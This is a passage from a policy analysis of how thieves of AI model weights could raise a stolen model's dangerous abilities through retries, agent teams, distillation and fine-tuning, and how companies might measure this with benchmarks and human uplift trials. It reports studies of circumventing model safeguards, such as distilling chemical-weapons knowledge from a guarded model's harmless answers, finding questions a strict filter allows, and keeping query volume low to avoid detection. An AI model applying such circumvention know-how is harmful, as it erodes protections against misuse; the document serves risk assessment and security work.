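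A thief who has no way to check the model's answers can ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. This works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Wallace and colleagues tried this method on biology questions with gpt-oss, the open model from the fine-tuning tests in the previous section, and it did not improve the results.

Finally, the task has to allow fresh starts. Someone looking for flaws in a downloaded program can run it a thousand times in private, but someone guessing passwords on a company's login page may lock the account after a few failures and alert the defenders. If each attempt on a live system carried a 1% risk of detection, 100 attempts would carry a 63% risk. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend separate assessments for tasks that an attacker can restart and those that an attacker can't.

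A company should plan its tests the same way. When testing how well a model finds software flaws, it should let the model retry until the score stops rising, and show that the score has stopped rising. When testing attacks on a defended network, the score on a single attempt is more relevant, although a thief may be able to rehearse on a copy of the network first.

### Why these methods did little for gpt-oss

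OpenAI's researchers tried similar methods on gpt-oss a few months later, such as having it choose among several possible next steps, and gained at most four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level set. They thought this might be feasible for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

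The two studies used very different models. Wei and colleagues' model often got stuck repeating the same command, which a fresh start or a new instruction can fix. Gpt-oss already had extensive training on long tasks and ran at its highest reasoning setting. Asking it to choose its next step relies on the same judgment that had led it to waste time and give up too early.

The baselines also differed. Wei and colleagues started from a single attempt, while OpenAI's puzzle scores already counted success in any of 12 attempts. By the formula above, a 10% chance of success per attempt becomes 72% over 12 attempts, and another 12 add only 20 points. OpenAI's starting score therefore already included the gains that take the fewest extra attempts.

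The difficulty of the puzzles also matters. Gpt-oss already did well on high school puzzles, where Wei and colleagues had found their improvement, so it had little room to improve on them. It rarely or never solved many of the professional puzzles, and solving those through retries takes a lot of computing.

OpenAI's result is good evidence about simple additions, but weak evidence about more elaborate scaffolding, which might help with faults such as poor planning.

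### What teams of agents add

More recent work shows that elaborate scaffolding can still improve a strong, heavily trained model. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with teams in which a lead agent assigns work to others. In each of the main test's 200 tasks, the agents had to rebuild a program from only its documentation and a copy they could run but not read. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, teams beat the single agent but cost three to seven times as much. The gains were largest on easy tasks.

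Using the extra agents only for planning worked as well as using them for everything, at half the cost. Adding agents to write or check code stopped helping beyond about four. In a smaller test that supplied the program's layout, planning was no longer the bottleneck, and help with writing the code was more useful.

A thief could also save money by running an expensive stolen model only for the hardest parts of a job and a free one for the rest. Samway and colleagues tested a similar mix, in which Sol led a team of models and the much cheaper Luna did the planning. This team got 47.5% of the improvement of an all-Sol team for 13.9% of the extra cost. When Luna wrote the code, the team did worse than Sol alone.

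These were software tasks, so the percentages may not carry over to hacking or biology, but they show why testing only one scaffold can mislead. A company that tried only the all-purpose team would overestimate what a thief has to pay, and one that tried only cheap agents as programmers would conclude that teams don't work. Testers should try several arrangements and plot the score against the cost of each. A thief also has to pay for this search, unless somebody has published which arrangement works best.

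### Running cost as a limit on thieves

If a model needs a lot of computing on every task to reach its best performance, its weights are worth less to a thief who can't pay for that computing. In principle, a company could then use weaker security against thieves with little money than the model's top score suggests, though whether this helps in practice depends on the price of computing.

The most demanding public test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours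 and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. The cheapest run cost about $50.

Easier tasks cost far less. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) describes a difficult puzzle from the institute's tests that GPT-5.5 solved in about ten minutes for $1.73. Digital Today reports that the institute estimated a human expert could need 12 hours for it. At the $150 an hour that METR uses for engineers, that time would cost $1,800.

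Prices also vary widely between models. The institute (AISI) let several models process up to 100 million tokens while attacking an older and easier network. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices cover an attempt whether or not it succeeds, and on average neither of the open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, got through the whole network.

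At $168 a network, RAND's lone amateur with $1,000 could pay for five, and the SL2 attacker with $10,000 could pay for 59. But that price reflects the cost of using a model on its owner's efficient, heavily shared machines. A thief with a terabyte of weights would have to rent 16 H100s and pay for them even when they are mostly idle. Running them for 15.4 hours would cost about $675 at October's transaction price and $1,470 at Amazon's. At those prices, the amateur could afford one attempt at most and the SL2 attacker between six and 14. This is a rough estimate, because OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-6.2 Astra and the model might run slower on rented chips.

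The extra cost per attack falls when a thief has many targets, because the same chips can run many attacks at once. It would matter little to a crime syndicate with $1 million. Running cost therefore limits only the poorest thieves, and mainly when they need the model for a few jobs.

The limit can fail even for them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that several people can run a model in parallel, and that one run can store its results for another to use. If someone posts stolen weights online, a hundred people can each pay for a few attempts at the same problem, and only one has to succeed. An attacker who spends $1,000 to find a flaw in a widely used program can also exploit it against many victims without paying to find it again.

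Running cost limits thieves more when the work needs huge amounts of computing throughout, such as replacing a large research team. But states are the thieves most interested in such work, and they are also the best able to pay for it.

### What more money can't buy

Using more computing on each task also helps only up to a point. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, although Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. On the older network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stopped making progress even though it had tokens left. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. If the problem was planning, better scaffolding might help it get further.

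A thief also doesn't automatically benefit when the developer's next model is cheaper to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% below GPT-6 Astra's, but someone who had stolen GPT-6 Astra would still have the less efficient model. Their costs would fall only if chips became cheaper, software improved or they trained the model further.

Zero Energy may overstate what a thief could do to a real company. No security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. But the institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because it measured whether the models could break into this one network, not the most they could do.

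### Scoring a model at each thief's running budget

Scores rise with spending, so a score means little unless the budget is also given. For example, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that AISI's estimates of how long a hacking task models can complete assume a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The definition of potential given earlier should therefore replace C(m) with C(m, b), the score of version m when the thief can spend b on each task. The thief's total budget has to cover both running the model and improving it.

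Suppose a model scores 60 when it can spend $10 on each task and 72 when it can spend $1,000, and the threshold is 70. If serious harm would take 500 successful tasks, causing it at the higher spending level would cost a thief at least $500,000. The company could reasonably use the score of 60 for a hacker with $10,000, who could afford only ten tasks at $1,000 each, and the score of 72 for a syndicate with $1 million. If a single success could cause the harm, the hacker could also afford to spend $1,000 on a task, and the company should use 72 for both.

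## Testing what distillation adds

A thief can distill a stronger model into the stolen one by training it on the stronger model's answers. They can also distill the stolen model into a smaller one that costs less to run and is easier to share.

A smaller model is usually less capable than its teacher, so the second direction rarely raises the highest score a thief can reach. It mainly helps thieves who can't afford to run the original. At October's transaction price, the 16 H100s needed for a terabyte of weights cost about $1,050 a day. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 64 gigabytes and fits on one H100, which costs $66 a day. RAND's lone amateur with $1,000 could run the larger model for less than a day and the smaller one for two weeks. Distillation into a smaller model can therefore raise C(m, b), the score a thief can get when spending b on each task,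 if b is small.

### What the weights add to the answers

Anyone who pays for access to a model can try to distill it, but they see only what the company sends them. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes such attackers by two limits: how many times they can query the model, and how many different questions they have available. A thief who holds the weights can query the model as often as their computers allow, with no one watching, and can ask about anything once they have removed the model's refusals.

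The thief also sees the model's full reasoning, which companies increasingly hide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that Claude now summarizes its reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training another model. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 3% on grade-school math problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Training on summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less than training on the full version.

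The weights also reveal the probability that the model gives to every possible next word. Suppose a teacher gives "rise" 60%, "increase" 30% and "grow" 10%. A bought answer contains only one of these words, while a thief with the weights sees the whole list. Training on bought answers adjusts the student to minimize

−log q(w),

where w is the word the teacher chose and q(w) is the probability the student gave it. With the teacher's full list of probabilities p, the student instead minimizes

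−Σ p(v) log q(v),

summed over every word v in the vocabulary. The second quantity is the average of the first over many answers drawn from the teacher. The probabilities therefore contain nothing that a buyer couldn't learn from enough repeated answers, but they greatly reduce the number needed.

In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean measured how much training data distillation saves on a speech recognition system. Trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels, the system classified 44.5% of sound frames correctly. With a teacher's probabilities for the same 3%, it reached 57.0%, close to the 58.9% it achieved with all the data. The saving for a modern language model could be quite different. Methods that use only the teacher's answers are also improving. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) presents a more effective one for people who can only query the teacher.

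### Cheap lessons in reasoning

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 worked answers, mostly from its large reasoning model R1. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a hard high school math competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to reason through reinforcement learning alone scored 47%.

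Muennighoff and colleagues used far fewer examples in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, published the same month. They trained another model of that size on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $19 at October's price. The model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before training and 15 afterward, or 17 when the researchers extended its reasoning. The $19 doesn't cover generating the Google model's answers or choosing 1,000 good questions from a pool of 59,000.

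A thief may not need to buy any answers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) used two ready-made collections, of 17,000 and 114,000 examples, to train models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

A student model can be too small to learn much from distillation. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that learning to reason helps models with about 7 billion parameters or more. Smaller models tend to produce long chains of wrong reasoning, which cost more to run and don't help. In *The Distillation Game*, the small Llama model scored only 12% to 16% on harder math after training on the worked answers, compared with 11% after training on final answers alone. Before any training, it scored around 1% on both tests, so some of the improvement probably came from just learning to answer in the expected form.

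These students had little or no training in long reasoning beforehand. A leading model stolen in 2026 has already had a lot of it, so $19 of training is unlikely to double its score. OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss is a closer comparison. Training on a stronger model's successful hacking solutions added at most four points in that experiment.

### Which gains carry over

A company that tests distillation on math also needs to know whether the gains extend to dangerous work. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) found that general reasoning habits can carry over to other subjects. It trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 4,500 worked solutions to logic puzzles, and the model improved at math and coding. Training also worked when the solutions came from a teacher in a different model family.

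Specialist knowledge seems to transfer less well. *MapSteal* (2026), which distilled GPT-4.1 into small models for medicine and cybersecurity, reports that gains in other fields varied by field and test. It collected only one set of teacher answers for each setup, so its margins of error probably understate the uncertainty.

Anthropic goes further, saying its own research found that distilled models can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking even when the teacher's answers contain little about either. Anthropic has published no figures or methods for this finding, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. The claim is more plausible for hacking, which depends heavily on planning and persistence, than for biology, where a model also needs specific facts.

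### Learning a dangerous subject from a guarded model

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment on dangerous knowledge. The researchers, several of them at Anthropic, tested whether a guarded model's harmless answers could make an open model more dangerous. They collected several thousand answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to harmless questions in a field close to chemical weapons. They then took four open models that no longer refused requests, fine-tuned them on those answers, and tested them on eight chemical weapons tasks.

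They measured the share of the gap between student and teacher that the training closed:

R = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before).

The teacher's score here is for a version without effective safeguards. Llama 3.3 70B recovered the most, 39%, and the smallest model recovered 25%. Training the students on their own answers or on textbooks helped little or made them worse, so most of the gain came from the teacher.

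The share of the gap recovered rose to 71% when the researchers used a newer teacher, Claude Opus 4. They still measured the gap up to the older teacher's level, so the student did not acquire 71% of what Opus 4 could do. More examples helped on some tasks, but on others the gains stopped after about 500. Answers from more distant sciences recovered only 7% to 17% of the gap, which fits the evidence that specialist knowledge transfers poorly.

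Safeguards on the teacher reduced the gain but did not prevent it. Openly harmful answers from the same teacher recovered 51% of the gap, while a matching set of harmless answers recovered 34%, about a third less. A much stricter filter refused nearly all the original questions, but the researchers found other harmless questions that it allowed, and those worked about as well as the originals.

The grading method makes the scores uncertain. Another AI model graded the answers, and it agreed with human experts in 88% of comparisons. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed with them in 72%, so the researchers had to control for length. The grader also caught only about half of the mistakes they planted, and a single mistake can ruin the result in this kind of chemistry. Counting technical keywords instead put the share recovered at 62% rather than 39%, but that method missed almost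 nine in ten planted mistakes. Nobody tested whether a person could carry out the instructions.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

US companies say competitors have been distilling their models on a large scale. According to Lawfare, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies in February 2026 of running coordinated distillation campaigns. In testimony to a House committee, Yusuf Mahmood quotes a memo in which OpenAI accuses DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

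By September Anthropic was accusing seven companies. It gave these counts for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

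The other two were SenseTime, which Anthropic says bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax, which it says set up a service reselling access to US models. The counts total about 190 million exchanges, but not all were answers for a student model to copy. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed those customers its replies.

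The accused companies have said little in public. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies Anthropic named in February had responded when it was published. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reported that DeepSeek did not immediately answer questions about OpenAI's memo. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote in the state-run Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

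The Chinese government responded more directly in September, after a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that US developers also use, and threatened countermeasures, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Some outside researchers also doubt particular cases. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several experts pointed to a lack of evidence when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling its Kimi K3 model.

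Anthropic alleges that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu collected solutions to hacking challenges from another US company's top model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. If that is right, part of GLM-5.3's large improvement over GLM-5.2 came from training on a stronger model's output. This is compatible with the company's statement that all the gains came from post-training, because distillation is a kind of post-training. No one outside the company knows how much of the improvement came from distillation.

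### If the ability leaks anyway

These campaigns suggest an objection to spending heavily on weight security. If competitors can copy a model's abilities by paying for its answers, a thief gains less by stealing the weights, and the company may be protecting abilities that are already spreading. Once a distiller publishes its own weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, anyone can download whatever it copied.

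Companies can slow distillation but probably can't stop it. Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that they have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this means the reasoning text extracted. If exchanges fell by the same proportion, a 90% cut would leave 19 million of the 190 million, more than the total Anthropic reported in February. A 99% cut would leave 1.9 million, over twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its small models.

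In the chemical weapons experiment, however, distillation lost much of the teacher's ability. Even in the best case with the original teacher, 61% of the gap remained. DeepSeek lost far less when it distilled R1, but it owned the teacher and could collect as many full worked answers as it wanted, as could a thief with the weights. The two experiments differ in subject and number of examples, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that distilling from stolen weights works better than distilling from guarded answers.

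Distilled models may also look better than they are. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios argues that these models' abilities may not hold up over time, and ASIS International reports his view that the models may appear comparable only on selected tests. He is making an argument in a trade dispute and not reporting a measurement. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* more usefully calls the benefits "very jagged". Distillation can greatly improve an ability that a developer has no training program of its own for, and do little for other abilities.

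The company also keeps some control over what it sells, which it would lose if the model were stolen. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to distill hacking ability from Claude Fable, then gave up because of the model's safeguards and moved to less protected models. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not on general sale. The objection is therefore reasonable for abilities that a company already sells with weak safeguards, particularly when a published model has clearly acquired them. But it doesn't justify relaxing security for an unreleased model, or for dangerous abilities that customers can only partly access.

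### Testing with teachers that don't exist yet

Fine-tuning on a fixed set of data depends only on the stolen model and the thief's resources. Distillation also depends on which teachers are available. Rearranging the earlier formula gives a rough estimate of what a thief could reach:

score after distillation = S + R × (T − S),

where S is the stolen model's score and T is the teacher's. Suppose the stolen model scores 60, the threshold is 70, and the thief can close 40% of the gap. If the best available teacher scores 65, the stolen model reaches 62. If another company later releases a teacher that scores 90, the same thief can reach 72. The stolen file has not changed, but its potential has crossed the threshold.

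Kaunismaa and colleagues observed this effect when the same Llama model improved more with each successive Anthropic or OpenAI teacher. Distillers can also switch teachers quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that releases a better model may therefore make its own older models more dangerous if someone has already stolen them.

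R can vary for the same student, so a company has to measure it. It should start with a version of its model that no longer refuses and train it on answers from the best teachers a thief could use. These include open models, which a thief can query without limits or monitoring. The company should also try its own strongest unreleased model as a teacher, to stand in for what competitors may soon sell. Using a competitor's paid model may breach the terms of service. That would not deter a thief, but the company may need to ask for permission.

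Two controls from the chemical weapons experiment are worth copying. Training another version of the model on its own answers shows how much of the gain comes from the teacher, and keeping answers to a similar length stops the grader from rewarding verbosity. The company should also repeat the training with different numbers of examples to test whether a thief who could afford more examples would get further.

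The teacher's answers can be cheap. The chemical weapons experiment used about 10 million tokens, which would cost $150 from a teacher that charged $15 per million. Buying so few tokens is also harder to notice than the campaigns above, which Anthropic detects partly by their volume. A thief with little money would spend more on renting enough chips to train a terabyte of weights.

The opposite direction needs a separate test. The company uses its model to teach student models of several sizes, then scores each student within what different thieves could spend on running it. If a student that fits on one chip keeps most of the dangerous ability, the company can't count on the cost of running the full model to keep that ability from amateurs.

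## Judging whether a higher score means more harm

Companies define their biological thresholds by how much a model helps people, not by test scores. OpenAI's High threshold, as Wallace and colleagues explain it, requires "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors", and Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training. If a thief's improvements raise a stolen model's score on a biology test from 60 to 72, the company still has to judge whether the extra 12 points would let anybody do something dangerous that they couldn't do before.

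A high score does not guarantee that a model will cause more harm. METR (2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But in the summer of 2025, novices who had o3 and similar models in a laboratory completed the work no more often than novices who had only the internet.

### What uplift measures

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with other available help. If a share p₁ of people succeed with the model and a share p₀ succeed without it, uplift can mean either the difference, p₁ − p₀, or the ratio, p₁ / p₀. Both depend on who the people are, what other help they have and which task they attempt. These invented figures show how much one model's uplift can vary:

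| Person and task | Success without the model | Success with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice writing a plan | 5% | 40% | 35 points | 8 |
| Expert writing a plan | 80% | 84% | 4 points | 1.05 |
| Novice doing the laboratory work | 2% | 3% | 1 point | 1.5 |
| Expert doing the laboratory work | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 |

The model greatly improves the novice's plan but hardly changes the expert's. In the laboratory, the novice improves by a larger ratio, but the expert gains ten times as many points. Expected harm depends on the gain in points, multiplied by the number of people who try and the damage each success would do. A large ratio can therefore be less worrying than it sounds if almost everybody still fails.

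The choice of comparison matters just as much. Most trials compare a model with the internet alone, and Anthropic now compares against the tools available in 2023. Both are reasonable ways to track the effect of AI as a whole, but they overstate what a thief gains. If a free open model would already get the novice in the first row to 35%, stealing the better model adds only 5 points rather than 35.

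Even a well-measured uplift is not a direct measure of harm, because an attacker also needs motive, materials and luck. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Early trials of written plans

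The first sizable studies tested models from 2023. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on questions about biological threats. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to detect anything but a very large effect. The results can't show that experts benefit more than students, because OpenAI gave only the experts a version that did not refuse to answer.

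*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study from the same month, compared attack plans that people wrote with and without a language model. According to AI CERTs, the plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh (2024) objected that RAND and OpenAI may have overstated their results, since RAND had studied only planning and OpenAI only information gathering.

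Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 mattered more because it contributed to the company's decision to apply ASL-3 protections. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the drafts. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% with the internet alone, 42% ± 11% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4, both without safeguards. Every participant made at least one mistake that would have ruined the plan.

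Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided beforehand that up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk. The result was below the first threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was the right reading of such a small trial, because taking both margins at their extremes gives a ratio anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that includes both thresholds.

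The upper threshold of five times was also impossible to reach, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. Once a company that uses ratios knows the control group's score, it should check that its threshold can be reached.

Few companies had anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

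### Similar models, different answers

Two larger studies published in February 2026 tested novices with much the same models, including o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The study that set tasks on a computer found a large uplift, while the one that had novices work in a laboratory found little or none.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 novices for eight sets of problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest set. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) appears to be a ratio of odds; the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. Novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

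The novices often did worse than the models did alone. They also gained nothing from the models on the one set for which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper. Novices with models scored 0.53 on that set, compared with 0.58 for those without. The researchers suspect that finding the paper would have been the hardest part. If so, much of a model's uplift on written tasks may come from finding knowledge, and that uplift shrinks when people can get the knowledge another way.

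In the laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without models. Each had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks that together represented work with viruses. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

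Of those with models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The researchers had sized the trial expecting rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

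Other measures suggested a modest benefit. On the easiest core task, growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they devised after seeing the results, and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not provide a huge uplift, though they may still have provided a smaller one.

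### Hands or bad advice

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people pick up by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, had already questioned whether companies' written tests capture such skills. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which supports this explanation.

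But Hong and colleagues also found that the models often recommended the wrong materials, which a novice may not notice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. They concluded that the models were frequently wrong, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

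Fine-tuning a stolen model can't give a novice manual skill, but better training or a search tool might correct the model's wrong advice. If those errors caused much of the failure, an improved model could provide uplift in the laboratory that the original did not. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for protection, arguing that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They draw on long laboratory experience, though a controlled trial with current models would be stronger evidence.

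Automation could eventually take over some of the manual work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone using harmless organisms. The test was entirely simulated, so it can't show whether the model could operate real equipment.

### Newer models and more skilled users

Trials of newer models have mostly involved experts writing plans. For its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs 16 hours to write a protocol for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked for 18 mistakes, any one of which would guarantee failure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of them, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at fewer than 1.8, and nobody produced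 a complete protocol.

The same two models scored almost equally on two automated tests of long virology tasks, with 0.79 and 0.81 on one and 0.91 and 0.94 on the other. A company that watched only those scores would have missed a drop of about a third in fatal mistakes. The drop is uncertain because the groups were small. In an earlier trial, people with the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than people with its successor, although they had an extra day.

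Several experts who examined Mythos Preview thought it helped users most in the subjects they knew least about. One of them cautioned that people may just not recognize errors outside their own field. Anthropic's September 2026 tests of Mythos 5.1 support this caution. Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes more often, while others carried them forward.

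In another of those tests, five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in using language models on a defensive problem in crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the two teams with plant disease specialists from the three with general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. No team worked without one, so the exercise can't measure uplift. But it suggests that skill with AI can partly make up for missing subject knowledge, and anyone able to improve a stolen model is likely to have that skill.

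Anthropic decided that the earlier Mythos 5 did not meet its threshold for novel weapons but thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This judgment is the most relevant to theft because a thief would have the model without safeguards.

### Hacking

Controlled evidence on hacking is thinner and older. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta had 62 of its employees, half of them security experts, attempt attacks with the internet alone and then with its Llama 3 405B model as well. Neither the experts nor the non-experts improved significantly with the model. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a beginner using AI agents for hacking puzzles and found that the agents' structure and guidance made it easier to get started, but a case study of one person can't show how large the effect is.

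Trials matter less when a model can complete the whole task by itself. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network without human help, so a novice who can start the software and leave it running should succeed about as often as the model. If that novice would have almost no chance without the model, the model's success rate is a fair estimate of the uplift, at least on targets like the one in the test.

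For skilled attackers, success rate may be the wrong measure. Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced groups that use AI to expand their operations. Such a group might already succeed in nine of ten attacks, so a model could not raise its success rate much. But if the model cut the labor per attack by 90%, the same staff could attack ten times as many targets. A company should therefore measure attacks per month of skilled work as well as success rates.

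### The missing trial

None of these trials gave participants a model with further training in the dangerous subject. The table lists the model versions participants used in five of the biology studies.

| Study | Main models | People | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 experts, 50 students | Refusals removed for experts; no tools |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Safeguards removed; research tools |
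| Hong and colleagues | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added later | 153 novices | Safety filters off |
| Zhang and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 | 57 novices | Safeguards on |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 28 biologists with PhDs, including 6 without a model | Mythos Preview: safeguards removed; research tools |

These trials cover, at best, a thief who removes the model's refusals and adds a search tool. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, partly because better tools could change it. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss had the opposite limitation, because its researchers tested the fine-tuned model only on benchmarks, without human users.

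Wallace and colleagues also note that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. A novice would therefore benefit from an improved model mainly if a more skilled person made it and passed it on. The company should assume a thief with the skills to improve the model, and measure uplift in trial participants who resemble the people who would end up using the improved version.

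### Designing a trial of an improved model

A useful trial would need three groups. The first would have the internet and the best open model, the second the company's model with its refusals removed, and the third that same model after improvements within the thief's budget. Comparing the third group with the second would show what the improvement adds, and comparing it with the first would show what the theft adds. The researchers could also avoid telling the second and third groups which version they had, which is impossible when one group has no model.

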